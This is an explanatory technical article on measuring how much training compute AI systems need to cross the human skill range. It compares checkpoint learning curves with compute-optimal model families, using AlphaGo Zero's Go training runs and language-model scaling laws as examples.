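# Measuring the human skill range in training compute: checkpoints of one run or separately trained models

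## The human skill range and how it is measured in training compute

The human skill range in a game or profession is the distance from a weak human performer to the best one. One way to measure it is to compare the computation needed to train a machine learning system to the weak performer's level with the computation needed to train one to the best performer's level. People who forecast AI progress want this number because it bears on how long AI systems will stay roughly as good as humans before they become better.

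The board game Go is a convenient example. In October 2017 the AI company DeepMind presented AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with random moves and learned only by playing against itself. Silver and Hassabis's *AlphaGo Zero* (2017) reports that after three days of training it beat the earlier AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. During those three days it passed through the upper part of the human range. *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?*, an essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimates by eye that the program reached about 2400 points on the Elo rating scale at hour 15, roughly the level of the 1,000th-best human, and about 4000 at hour 40, somewhat better than the best human.

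The width of the human range in Go depends on which quantities are compared. The difference between fifteen and forty hours of training is about one day, but the ratio is a little under three, or not quite half an order of magnitude in computation. The range may well be wider than that, because the same essay warns that timing the levels within one training run can make progress look misleadingly fast.

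### Training compute and the two widths

Training compute is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. If a program learns by playing games against itself, this includes the operations used to generate those games, which can be most of the total. According to Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations for every move of self-play. Each simulation called the neural network.

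Because budgets differ by such large multiples, the usual unit is the order of magnitude (OOM), a factor of ten. If a system reaches the bottom of the human range with compute C_low and the top with compute C_top, then

width = log10(C_top / C_low)

A hundredfold rise in training compute is 2 orders of magnitude (OOMs), and a threefold rise is about 0.48. If a run passes the lower mark at hour 15 and the upper mark at hour 40, the width is log10(40/15), or 0.43 OOMs, provided the machines did the same amount of arithmetic in each hour. The speed of the hardware cancels out of the ratio, but the width still depends on how long the run lasted before the lower mark, because compute is counted from the first operation. A program that took the same 25 hours between hour 100 and hour 125 would have a width of only 0.1 OOMs. Elapsed time, such as "a day", is therefore a poor unit for the range.

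Two quite different experiments can supply C_low and C_top.

One way to measure the human skill range is to follow a single training run. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, partway through training. Plotting the checkpoints' skill against the compute used so far gives the run's learning curve. The **single-run width** is the number of orders of magnitude (OOMs) of compute between the points where the curve passes the bottom and the top of the human range.

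The other experiment uses a model family, which is a set of models trained by the same method but with different sizes and training lengths. The compute frontier is the line through the family's best result at each compute budget. The **family width** is the number of OOMs between the smallest budget at which any member reaches the bottom of the range and the smallest at which any member reaches the top.

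Single-run width and family width can differ greatly even when the game, training method and two human levels are the same. Suppose, for illustration, that a large model passes the lower mark after 10^20 FLOP and the upper mark after 3 × 10^20. Its single-run width is 0.48 OOMs. If a smaller model from the same family could have reached the lower mark with 10^19 FLOP, and no model in the family could reach the upper mark with less than 3 × 10^20, the family width is log10(30), or about 1.5 OOMs. The single-run width is smaller because the large model uses ten times as much compute as the smaller one to reach the lower mark.

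Both widths are for a fixed training method. Because methods improve over time, forecasters also use effective compute, which is the amount of training compute an older method would have needed to get the same result. An increase measured in OOMs of effective compute can come from better algorithms, more training compute, or both.

### Elo ratings

To say when a program passes a human level, one needs programs and humans on a common scale. In Go and chess that scale is usually Elo, named after the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo. The difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other:

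P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Take A at 2600 and B at 2400. The exponent is −200/400 = −0.5, ten to that power is 0.316, and A's chance of winning is 1/1.316, or 76%. A gap of 400 points gives 91%. Across the 1,600 points in Redwood Research's reading of AlphaGo Zero, the formula has the later checkpoint losing about one game in 10,000 to the earlier one. (Silver and colleagues print the formula with the exponential function where the power of ten should be. That version would give 62% for a 200-point gap, but Silver and colleagues themselves put such a gap at 75%, which fits only base ten.)

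Elo ratings have no natural zero, since adding 500 points to every player's rating changes no prediction. The best human's rating relative to the programs therefore depends on games between programs and people. Silver and colleagues anchored their scale with two matches, an early AlphaGo against the European champion Fan Hui and a later AlphaGo against Lee Sedol. They write that without these matches, self-play bias would make AlphaGo's ratings unrealistically high. The second match had only five games, so it is weak evidence for the anchor, and an error in the anchor would shift the whole human range up or down the program's learning curve.

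The formula also assumes that strength is transitive, so if A usually beats B and B usually beats C, A should beat C by a predictable margin. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) cites rock-paper-scissors as a game where this assumption fails so badly that Elo ratings carry no information. Go is far less extreme, but a program trained only against its own earlier versions might be better at beating them than at beating people.

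### From rank to standard deviations

Elo points do not carry over from Go to chess, let alone to software engineering or school exams. For comparisons between fields Redwood Research converts a human's rank into standard deviations (SDs), on the assumption that skill in the field follows a normal distribution. The player of rank r among N people has a share r/N of the field at or above their level. The position in SDs is the point on the normal curve that leaves that share to its right:

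z = Φ⁻¹(1 − r/N)

where Φ⁻¹ is the normal quantile function, which any statistics package supplies. In a field of 100,000, rank 1,000 is the top 1%, which lies 2.3 SDs above the mean. Rank 1 is the top 0.001%, at 4.3 SDs. The gap between them is about 1.9 SDs.

| Rank | SDs above the mean, field of 100,000 | SDs above the mean, field of 1 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.28 | 2.33 |
| 1,000 | 2.33 | 3.09 |
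| 100 | 3.09 | 3.72 |
| 10 | 3.72 | 4.26 |
| 1 | 4.26 | 4.75 |

Each tenfold improvement in rank covers fewer SDs than the one before it, so the gap between 10,000th and 1,000th is about twice the gap between 10th and 1st. With a million players, the gap between 1,000th and 1st would be 1.7 SDs instead of 1.9, a modest change given the uncertainty about who counts as a Go player.

The normal curve is the weaker assumption. A ranking gives the order of players but not the distances between them, so the conversion takes those distances from the assumed curve. If the best player in the world is far ahead of the tenth-best, the conversion cannot show it. The conversion also stops at rank 1, so without extrapolation, a program that finishes "somewhat better than the best human" gets the same score as the best human.

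Dividing a gap in SDs by a width in OOMs gives a rate in SDs per OOM, which is how many standard deviations of human skill a model gains for each tenfold increase in compute. A system that gains 1.9 SDs over one OOM has a rate of 1.9 SDs per OOM. If the same gain takes only half an OOM, the rate is 3.8, so any uncertainty about the width makes the rate uncertain too.

### Where the range begins and ends

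The human range has no agreed lower end. Go grades run from 30 kyu, a beginner, through the amateur dan grades to 9 dan professional. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that computer programs took more than 30 years to cross the range if it starts at beginner level, from before 1987 until 2017. The dates at the low end are rough because early programs did not play in tournaments and so had no ratings.

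The 30-year and 25-hour figures don't contradict each other, because they measure different things, and neither can be converted into the other. The 25 hours is how long one algorithm took on one set of machines, starting from the level of the 1,000th-best human. The 30 years starts from the level of a beginner and includes the time it took to invent the algorithms and for the machines to become available.

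In chess, the width of the human range depends heavily on the lower endpoint. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts a beginner at about 800 Elo and the highest recorded human rating at 2882, a span of 2,082 points that took programs about 49 years to cross. A range starting at 2400 would span only 482 points, less than a quarter as many. If each tenfold increase in compute added 1,000 points (a made-up rate), the same experimental results would give a range of 2.1 OOMs starting from the beginner and 0.5 OOMs starting from 2400.

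For professions, the median practitioner is a more natural lower mark than a novice. In a field of 100,000, the best practitioner is 4.3 SDs above the median, which is more than double the distance between rank 1,000 and the best. Employers narrow the range further by hiring selectively. Redwood Research supposes that the median employee of an AI company is already 1.5 SDs above the median of a wider field of 2 million, and that the few best researchers are 4.5 SDs above it, which leaves a gap of 3 SDs. The lower mark could also be the level an average person would reach after years of serious practice, which excludes most of the beginner's end of the range.

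Some forecasts define the endpoints without reference to people. A report from the grantmaker Open Philanthropy estimates how much more effective compute it takes to train AI that could readily perform 100% of cognitive tasks than AI that could perform 20% of them, weighting the tasks by their economic value in 2020. Its best guess is 4 OOMs. The difference between this figure and the half an OOM for Go doesn't show that either is wrong, because the two ranges start and end at different levels of ability.

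Comparing the single-run width with the family width is therefore meaningful only if both use the same two human levels and the same conditions of play. Silver and colleagues gave the players on their learning curves 0.4 seconds per move, but allowed 5 seconds in the tournament between finished programs. More thinking time makes the same checkpoint stronger, so the run would reach any given human level at an earlier checkpoint.

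### Three ways of measuring

Following one run takes by far the least compute of the methods, but it yields only a single-run width. AlphaGo Zero's training process produced a checkpoint every 1,000 steps and tested each in 400 games against the best network so far, to choose which network would generate the next self-play games. The shorter of the program's two runs had 700,000 steps, so it produced about 700 checkpoints and 280,000 test games, compared with 4.9 million self-play games. The learning curve was a by-product of training, apart from some games against opponents with known ratings.

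A checkpoint envelope gets closer to the family width. The experimenter trains many models of different sizes, saves checkpoints from all of them, and keeps the best checkpoint from any run at each amount of compute. The line through these checkpoints estimates the compute frontier. Jones did this for Hex, a game in which two players race to connect opposite sides of a board, using AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero. He trained about 200 models, from a single layer of one neuron up to eight layers of 1,024, and saved 2,800 snapshots evenly spaced in the logarithm of compute. Training took about 500 hours on consumer graphics cards, and the evaluation matches took another 100. The experiment needed so little compute because the boards were small, at most nine cells by nine. The method uses less compute than other ways of finding a frontier because each run provides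 candidates at many different amounts of compute.

An envelope does not guarantee that a checkpoint is as good as a model whose training was planned to end at that point. Developers usually follow a learning-rate schedule, which makes the updates to the model smaller towards the end of a run, and a checkpoint from the middle has not had that final phase. The direct remedy is to train separate models at each compute budget. For every budget, the experimenter tries several model sizes, fits the schedule to the length of each run, and keeps the best finished model. If the sizes and lengths cover the right region, that model is compute-optimal, meaning that its size and training length give the best result for its budget.

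Separate runs take the most compute, though less than the number of models suggests, because the small budgets add little. With budgets half an OOM apart and five model sizes at each, the whole series takes a little over seven times the compute of its largest single run, however many small budgets it includes. That is affordable for a board game on a small board, but when one run already strains a laboratory's budget, it is a reason to settle for that run's checkpoints. Redwood Research had no figures from separate compute-optimal runs for AlphaGo Zero, and estimated its SDs per OOM from the learning curve of one run.

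## How a fixed model size changes the width

A neural network normally keeps the same number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) throughout training, whereas a model family uses larger models for larger amounts of training compute. For language models, a standard formula gives how much the single-run width and the family width differ for this reason alone.

### The loss formula

Language models learn to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a text. A model's loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so better predictions mean a lower loss. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They fitted the final losses with

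L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

- L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens.
- E is the loss an ideal predictor would still have, since nobody can predict text perfectly.
- A/N^a, the size term, is the extra loss a model of N parameters would have even with unlimited training.
- B/D^b, the data term, is the extra loss from stopping after D tokens.
- A, B, a and b are positive constants estimated from the runs. (Hoffmann and colleagues write α and β for the exponents a and b.)

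Training compute is approximately C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. For each token, the forward pass does one multiplication and one addition per parameter. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, takes twice as many operations, for a total of six per parameter per token. Hoffmann and colleagues compared this approximation with a fuller count for six model sizes, and the fuller count was between 1% lower and 10% higher. An error of 10% is only 0.04 OOMs.

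If skill depends on loss alone, any model reaches the bottom of the human range when its loss falls to some value L1, and the top when it falls to a lower value L2. Training can't reduce E, so to cross the range it has to lower the reducible loss, x = L − E, from x1 = L1 − E to x2 = L2 − E.

### Deriving the two widths

For the family, the developer chooses the best N and D at each budget. Suppose they raise N by 1% and lower D by 1%, which leaves C almost unchanged. The size term shrinks by a fraction 0.01a of itself, and the data term grows by a fraction 0.01b of itself. At the best split these two changes cancel, which gives

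a · A/N^a = b · B/D^b

So everywhere on the compute frontier the size term makes up the same share of x, namely b/(a + b), and the data term makes up the other a/(a + b). To divide x by some factor r, the developer has to divide both terms by r. That takes r^(1/a) times as many parameters and r^(1/b) times as many tokens. Compute is proportional to their product, so

family width = (1/a + 1/b) · log10(x1/x2)

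*Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) proves a matching result for agents that learn by trial and error, with interactions in place of tokens.

A single run has a fixed N, so its size term stays at one value, s, from beginning to end. The whole improvement has to come from the data term, which falls from x1 − s to x2 − s. Compute now grows only through D:

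single-run width = (1/b) · log10((x1 − s)/(x2 − s))

A larger model has a smaller s, and a smaller s gives a narrower width. Writing r for x1/x2, three choices of model size give:

- Compute-optimal at the top of the range, s = x2 · b/(a + b): width = (1/b) · log10(((a + b)r − b)/a)
- Compute-optimal at the bottom, s = x1 · b/(a + b): width = (1/b) · log10(ar/(a + b − br))
- Far too large throughout, s close to zero: width = (1/b) · log10(r)

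For the model sized for the bottom, the denominator shrinks to zero when r reaches 1 + a/b. At that value of r and above, the model's size term is at least as large as x2, so no amount of training data will get the model to the top.

### A worked example

If a = b = 1/3 and r = 1.5, reducible loss has to fall by a third, for example from x1 = 1.5 to x2 = 1. On the frontier, each term is then half of x.

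| Model | Size term | Data term, bottom to top | Compute grows by | Width in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sized for the bottom | 0.75 | 0.75 to 0.25 | 27 times | 1.43 |
| Sized for the top | 0.5 | 1.0 to 0.5 | 8 times | 0.90 |
| Eight times larger than that | 0.25 | 1.25 to 0.75 | 4.6 times | 0.67 |
| Far too large | about 0 | 1.5 to 1.0 | 3.4 times | 0.53 |
| Family | 0.75 to 0.5 | 0.75 to 0.5 | 11.4 times | 1.06 |

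The single-run width therefore ranges from half the family width to well above it, although every row uses the same formula, exponents and two skill levels. At r = 2, the size term of the model sized for the bottom equals x2, so that model would need infinite data to reach the top, whereas the family reaches it with 1.8 OOMs more compute.

One can also account for the gap without the formula. At each end of the range, divide the compute this run has used by the least that any member of the family would need to reach the same level, and call the result the run's excess factor. Then

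single-run width = family width + log10(excess factor at the top) − log10(excess factor at the bottom)

This follows from the definitions, so it holds for any family. In the example, the model sized for the top uses no excess compute to reach the top but 1.42 times the necessary compute to reach the bottom, which reduces its width by 0.15 OOMs. The model sized for the bottom uses 2.37 times the necessary compute to reach the top, which increases its width by 0.37 OOMs.

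Some model in between has to give exactly the family width. Here it is the one that is compute-optimal at x = 1.2, a little above the middle of the range measured in OOMs of compute. Nearby sizes give almost the same width, since a model slightly off the optimal size wastes little compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, calculated from an earlier loss formula that a model between 0.6 and 2.2 times the optimal size needs at most about 20% more compute, or 0.08 OOMs, to reach the same loss. Over a range about one OOM wide, an experimenter who picks a middling size can keep the excess near or below that at both ends. But people mostly look at learning curves from models built for another purpose, often to be as strong as possible at the end of training.

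### Why the curve touches the frontier once

On a log-log plot of x against compute, the frontier is a straight line with slope −1/(1/a + 1/b). In the example the slope is −1/6, so each tenfold rise in compute cuts reducible loss by 32%.

The slope of a single run's curve at any point is −b times the data term's share of x. Early in training, the data term is nearly all of x, so the slope is close to −b. At that slope, with b = 1/3, a tenfold increase in compute cuts reducible loss by 54%. As the data term shrinks, the fixed size term makes up a growing share of x, and the curve flattens towards a floor.

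The two slopes are equal when the data term's share is a/(a + b), which is the condition for the model to be compute-optimal. The run's curve touches the frontier at that point but can't cross it, because the frontier is by definition the best result at every budget. Everywhere else the curve lies above the frontier, and it is steeper than the frontier before the point of contact and flatter after it.

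A range before the point of contact will look too narrow on the run's learning curve, and one after it will look too wide. If the range contains the point of contact, the two errors partly cancel. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the same family of curves under this formula, with smaller models improving faster for a given amount of compute early on, then leveling off at a higher loss.

The formula also implies that all these curves have the same shape. Divide a run's compute and its reducible loss by their values at the point of contact, and N disappears from the equation:

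x/x* = b/(a + b) + a/(a + b) · (C/C*)^(−b)

where x* and C* are the values at that point. There is some experimental support for this. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) rescaled measured loss curves in nearly this way, using the end of each compute-optimal run as the reference point, and found them almost identical across model sizes. If that holds generally, the gap between the two widths depends on the ratio x1/x2 and on where the point of contact lies relative to the range, but not on how large the models are in absolute terms.

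The gap between the single-run width and the family width grows with the length of the range, because more of a longer range falls in the early, steep part of the curve. For a model sized for the top of the range, with both exponents at 1/3, the single-run width is 96% of the family width when x1/x2 is 1.1, 85% when it is 1.5, and 70% when it is 4.

All of this depends on the network staying the same size during training. Kaplan and colleagues point out that methods that add parameters along the way might keep a run on the frontier throughout, in which case the single-run width would equal the family width.

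### The limit for an oversized model

For a model that is far too large, the ratio of the two widths has a simple form:

single-run width / family width = (1/b) / (1/a + 1/b) = a/(a + b)

Crossing the range along the frontier takes (1/a) · log10(r) orders of magnitude more parameters and (1/b) · log10(r) orders of magnitude more data. An oversized model already has more parameters than it needs at either end, so its compute grows across the range only because it trains on more data.

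The same fraction describes how developers should split a growing compute budget between parameters and tokens. According to *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026), the optimal number of parameters grows as C^(b/(a + b)) and the optimal number of tokens as C^(a/(a + b)). The limiting ratio therefore equals 1 minus the exponent for optimal model size. If parameters and data should grow equally fast, both exponents are 0.5, and the oversized model crosses the human skill range in half the family width.

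This limit is also the minimum width, because any smaller model has a larger size term and therefore a wider crossing. A single run could cross the range in a third of the family width only if optimal model size grew at least as fast as C^0.67.

Kaplan and colleagues put that exponent at 0.73, which gives a limiting ratio of 0.27. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated it in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, which give ratios of 0.50 to 0.54. They attribute part of the difference from Kaplan's estimate to learning-rate schedules that did not match the length of the runs.

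Another part of the difference comes from how parameters are counted. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) cites a finding that counting the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into lists of numbers, raised the fitted a from 0.135 to 0.366. If b stayed at 0.366 (assumed here only for the arithmetic), that change would move the limiting ratio from 0.27 to 0.50, about the whole distance between the two groups. For language models, the ratio near one half is better supported.

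### The example with published constants

The constants Hoffmann and colleagues published need some care because they fit the data poorly. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. The original fit was poor mainly because the fitting program had stopped too early and the paper had rounded the exponents. The refit implies that the best ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter, while the original constants imply about 70. The lower ratio is in line with the other two methods in the original paper and with how Hoffmann and colleagues trained their own large model, Chinchilla.

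In *Skaling* (2026), Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues at Meta's AI research laboratory FAIR fitted the formula to two other sets of runs. One was Farseer, a published collection of 404 model configurations, and the other was 134 configurations that they trained themselves.

The widths in the following table are calculated from these fits, for the same ratio x1/x2 = 1.5. Nobody compared these models with people.

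| Fit | a | b | Family | Sized for the top | Sized for the bottom | Far too large | Limiting ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded | 0.339 | 0.285 | 1.14 | 0.99 | 1.45 | 0.62 | 0.54 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.99 | 0.84 | 1.37 | 0.48 | 0.49 |
| Videau and colleagues, Farseer runs | 0.27 | 0.24 | 1.39 | 1.20 | 1.80 | 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Videau and colleagues, own runs | 0.34 | 0.31 | 1.09 | 0.94 | 1.42 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

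The widths vary by about 40% between fits, but the proportions hardly change. In every row, the width for the model sized for the top is 85% to 87% of the family width, and the limiting ratio is close to a half. Besiroglu and colleagues give a standard error of about 0.02 for the exponent used to calculate that ratio.

Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, is a real example of an oversized model. Its developers trained it on 300 billion tokens, about one per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues used the same compute to train Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, and Chinchilla did better across a large range of tests. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, the size term is only 28% of Gopher's final reducible loss, while the optimal share is 51%. If a range with x1/x2 = 1.5 ends at Gopher's final loss, Gopher's run would cross it in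 0.62 OOMs, compared with 0.99 for the family. Chinchilla's run would take 0.85 OOMs to cross a range of the same ratio ending at Chinchilla's final loss.

Fixing the ratio x1/x2 leaves out the uncertainty in E, the irreducible loss. Human levels would correspond to particular losses, and the ratio for two given losses depends on E. Suppose the range runs from a loss of 2.3 down to 2.1. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated E at 1.69, which makes the ratio 1.49. Besiroglu and colleagues estimated it at 1.82, which makes the ratio 1.71. The order of the two fits then reverses, with a family width of 1.12 OOMs under the original constants and 1.30 under the refitted ones.

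The refitted constants also show what the two routes would look like in practice:

- A model of 13.4 billion parameters is compute-optimal at the top. It passes 2.3 after 23 billion tokens and 2.1 after 267 billion, for a single-run width of 1.06 OOMs.
- A model of 2.9 billion parameters is compute-optimal at the bottom. It passes 2.3 after 62 billion tokens, having used 58% as much compute as the larger model had at that loss. To reach 2.1 it would need about 11 trillion tokens, and its single-run width is 2.25 OOMs.

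With the original constants, the model sized for the bottom of the range has a width of only 1.42. This figure changes the most between the two fits because the lowest loss that model can reach is so close to the loss at the top of the range. In the refit, the model would reach a loss of 2.065 with unlimited data, just 0.035 below the top.

### How far to trust the calculation

Videau and colleagues found that the formula's errors grow when N and D are out of proportion, as when a very small model is trained for a very long time or a very large one is trained briefly. When they used it to predict runs with more data than it had been fitted on, its predictions were off by an average of 2.0% on the Farseer runs and 1.4% on their own. At a loss of 2.1, that is an error of 0.03 to 0.04, about the same as the distance between the smaller model's floor and the top of the range. The width of 2.25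 OOMs is therefore little better than a guess, and the 2.9-billion-parameter model may not reach the top of the range at all.

Evidence is also limited for oversized models. Besiroglu and colleagues excluded the five runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter from their fit, because some of them had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. Kaplan and colleagues warn that a power law for the learning curve breaks down very early in training. A very oversized model might pass through the human range during that early phase, when there is no evidence that the limiting ratio holds.

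The single-run width of an oversized model is also uncertain because the data exponent, b, varies when each model size is fitted separately. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the full formula and gets exponents of 0.347 for model size and 0.367 for data, nearly the same as Besiroglu and colleagues. Its separate fits give data exponents mostly between 0.3 and 0.6, with a mean of 0.41. The width is proportional to 1/b, so for a ratio of 1.5, exponents in that range give widths from 0.29 to 0.59 OOMs, compared with 0.48 from the joint fit. Some of the spread is probably noise, since each separate fit estimates a floor, a coefficient and an exponent from the runs of one size.

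Videau and colleagues propose a remedy for the errors at the extremes, which is to raise the sum of the two terms to a power k:

L = E + (A/N^a + B/D^b)^k

With k = 1 this is the usual formula. The best k was between 0.31 and 0.45 on their two sets of runs, and much closer to 1 on the measurements from Hoffmann and colleagues. The derivation of the widths still works with x^(1/k) in place of x, so the family width becomes (1/k) · (1/a + 1/b) · log10(x1/x2), and the limiting ratio is still a/(a + b). With the new exponents, that ratio is 0.45 for the Farseer runs, down from 0.53, and 0.54 for their own, up from 0.52. These changes are fairly small, which is some reason to take "about half" seriously for language models, at least as long as the model isn't so oversized that the early phase of training matters.

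The calculation also treats every checkpoint as a finished model. Checkpoints from the middle of a run have not gone through the final phase of the learning-rate schedule, so a real learning curve can lie above the calculated one even when the constants are right.

The last assumption is that the data stay the same and never run out. If a developer saves the best text for the end of a run, the curve will steepen late for reasons unrelated to model size. Running out of fresh text affects the family as well. *Practical Scaling Laws* proposes a formula in which a limited stock of data sets a lowest achievable loss above E. Under this formula, the best achievable loss gets worse beyond a certain model size, even with unlimited compute. If the top of the human range lay below that lowest loss, neither a single run nor the family would reach it, and neither width would exist until someone found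 more data or a better training method.

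## AlphaGo Zero's two training runs

AlphaGo Zero generates its training data by playing against itself, so it cannot run out. The quality of those games changes as the program improves, and the program chooses its moves with a search as well as a neural network. Both facts affect its single-run width, but the loss formula for language models includes neither.

### The training loop

The network takes a Go position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, which is an estimate of how likely the player to move is to win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then uses the network to look ahead. Silver and colleagues trained the network with the following loop:

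1. For every move, the program runs 1,600 simulations. Each one follows a line of play from the current position, favouring moves that have led to high values so far and moves that the network rates as probable but the search has seldom tried. At the first position not yet in the search tree, the network estimates the value, and the program updates the averages along the line.
2. The program chooses a move according to how often the search visited each one. For the first 30 moves it samples in proportion to the visits, which keeps the games varied. After that it plays the most visited move.
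3. When the game ends, the program stores each position together with the search's visit counts and the eventual winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities come closer to the search's visit shares and its values come closer to the actual results. Each training step uses 2,048 positions from the latest 500,000 games.
5. If a new checkpoint wins more than 55% of its test games against the best network so far, it takes over self-play.

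The loop works because the search usually picks stronger moves than the network would alone. The network learns to suggest those moves immediately, and a search that starts from better suggestions finds even stronger moves.

Self-play (step 1) uses almost all of the compute. McAllester (2020) estimates in the lecture slides *AlphaZero Results* that the shorter of the two runs fit about eight years of thinking time into three days. At 0.4 seconds per move, that is about 630 million moves, or a trillion network evaluations. The training steps covered 1.4 billion positions. Even if each position took as much compute as three evaluations, because of the backward pass, self-play used more than 200 times as much compute as training.

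The total in FLOP is unknown because Silver and colleagues did not publish how many chips generated the games. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019), who reimplemented the method at Facebook in *ELF OpenGo*, suspect that those chips were the most expensive part of the original. However, the width of the human range depends only on the ratio of compute between two points in a run. Within one run, the network stays the same size and the search always uses 1,600 simulations, so each hour uses about the same compute as long as the number of machines doesn't change. Silver and colleagues write that training continued without human intervention, so a change of hardware partway through is unlikely.

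### Which run reached which milestone

| | Shorter run | Longer run |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 20 residual blocks | 40 residual blocks |
| Duration | about 3 days | about 40 days |
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Simulations per move | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Training steps | 700,000 | 3.1 million |
| First learning-rate cut, at 400,000 steps | about hour 41 | about day 5 |
| Second cut, at 600,000 steps | about hour 62 | about day 8 |
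| Final Elo | no figure stated | 5,185 |

A residual block is a group of layers whose output the network adds to the group's input. Each learning-rate cut was tenfold, and the times of the cuts are estimates based on training steps coming at an even pace.

AlphaGo Zero's results after three days and after 40 days came from different networks. In DeepMind's announcement, Silver and Hassabis give these results one after the other without mentioning this, so the two runs are easy to mistake for one. The shorter run overtook AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten Lee Sedol, after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after 72. The longer run produced the rating of 5,185 and an 89–11 win over AlphaGo Master. Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 in online games, isn't a checkpoint of either run because its training started from human games.

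Silver and colleagues rated the programs in a tournament with 5 seconds per move. AlphaGo Master's rating was 4,858, AlphaGo Lee's was 3,739, and that of AlphaGo Fan, the version that beat Fan Hui, was 3,144. The Elo formula predicts that the final AlphaGo Zero would beat Master in 87% of games. It won 89%, so the ratings predict results well, at least between these two closely related programs.

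The shorter run's final strength has to be estimated from its match. A player that wins all 100 games is probably at least 600 points stronger than its opponent, because a smaller gap would give it less than a 5% chance of doing so. That puts the run's final rating at about 4,350 or higher.

### Greenblatt's estimate

In the June 2025 Redwood Research essay, Ryan Greenblatt read two points by eye from the shorter run's learning curve, 2,400 Elo at hour 15 and 4,000 Elo at hour 40. The points are 0.43 OOMs apart in compute and 1.94 SDs apart in a field of 100,000, which gives 4.6 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt rounds this to "closer to 4" and gives a range of 2 to 4 in his main text, partly because he doubts that the curve measures the right thing.

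He gives several reasons for doubt. Historical progress through the human range in Go was slower than 4 SDs per OOM would predict. Learning-rate decay and a poorly chosen model size can make progress within one run look too fast. The longer run seems to have used more compute to reach both 2,400 and 4,000, which he takes as some evidence that model size makes a substantial difference. From circumstantial evidence, he guesses that the original AlphaGo, which began by imitating human games, crossed the range much more slowly.

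We can partly check Greenblatt's reading against the published milestones. The World Economic Forum (2017) put the rating of Ke Jie, then the best human player, at about 3,700. AlphaGo Lee's rating is almost the same, and the shorter run passed AlphaGo Lee at hour 36. If hour 36 marks the top of the human range, the range is 0.38 OOMs wide and skill rises by 5.1 SDs per OOM. Greenblatt's figure of 4,000 is therefore a little above that top, and his estimate of the width is slightly too large.

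Changing one assumption at a time gives the following results:

| Assumption | Width in OOMs | Gap in SDs | SDs per OOM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's reading, field of 100,000 | 0.43 | 1.94 | 4.6 |
| Lower mark at hour 12 | 0.52 | 1.94 | 3.7 |
| Lower mark at hour 18 | 0.35 | 1.94 | 5.6 |
| Upper mark at hour 37 | 0.39 | 1.94 | 4.9 |
| Upper mark at hour 43 | 0.46 | 1.94 | 4.2 |
| Field of 1 million players | 0.43 | 1.66 | 3.9 |
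| Field of 10 million players | 0.43 | 1.48 | 3.5 |
| 2,400 Elo is rank 300, not 1,000 | 0.43 | 1.52 | 3.6 |
| 2,400 Elo is rank 3,000, not 1,000 | 0.43 | 2.38 | 5.6 |

A three-hour error changes the estimate more than twice as much at the lower mark as at the upper one, because it is a larger share of the compute used by then. Misjudging the human rank that corresponds to 2,400 Elo has about as large an effect. If the marks were at hours 12 and 43 and the field had 10 million players, the rate would fall to 2.7. So misreading the graph could plausibly change the estimate by about a third, but halving it would take several errors in the same direction.

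Errors of a few hours are also possible because strength can fluctuate during training. Silver and colleagues report smooth progress, but Tian and colleagues found large swings in strength between checkpoints, which did not shrink when they lowered the learning rate. Their system did not require a new checkpoint to pass a test before it generated games. In such a run, the program may pass a human level, fall below it and pass it again, so the measured width of the human range depends on which crossing the experimenter counts.

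### The learning rate

Learning-rate decay probably had little to do with the speed of this crossing, because nearly all of it took place at one constant learning rate. If training ran at an even pace, hours 15 and 40 correspond to about 146,000 and 389,000 training steps, and the first learning-rate cut came at step 400,000.

Cutting the learning rate earlier might have made the crossing even quicker. Tian and colleagues trained for 500,000 steps at each of three learning rates, and judged from the win rates that 250,000 steps at each could have given similar performance. If that also holds for AlphaGo Zero, a cut before hour 40 could have let it reach the upper mark sooner without changing when it reached the lower one.

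The comparison with separately trained models is less clear, because DeepMind published no runs planned to end at these earlier points. A run planned to end at hour 12 would have its own learning-rate cuts and might reach 2,400. Another, planned to end before hour 40, might reach 4,000. Whether the width grows or shrinks depends on which run saves the larger fraction of its compute.

### Search during play

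The ratings on the learning curve are for the network and search combined. Silver and colleagues tested the longer run's final network without search, having it play the move it gave the highest probability. Its rating was 3,055, compared with 5,185 with search. The difference of 2,130 points is larger than the distance between Greenblatt's two marks.

Without search, the network was still below AlphaGo Fan after 40 days of training, and about 650 points below Ke Jie. If programs had to play without search, the longer run would have no single-run width for this range, because it never reached the top of the range.

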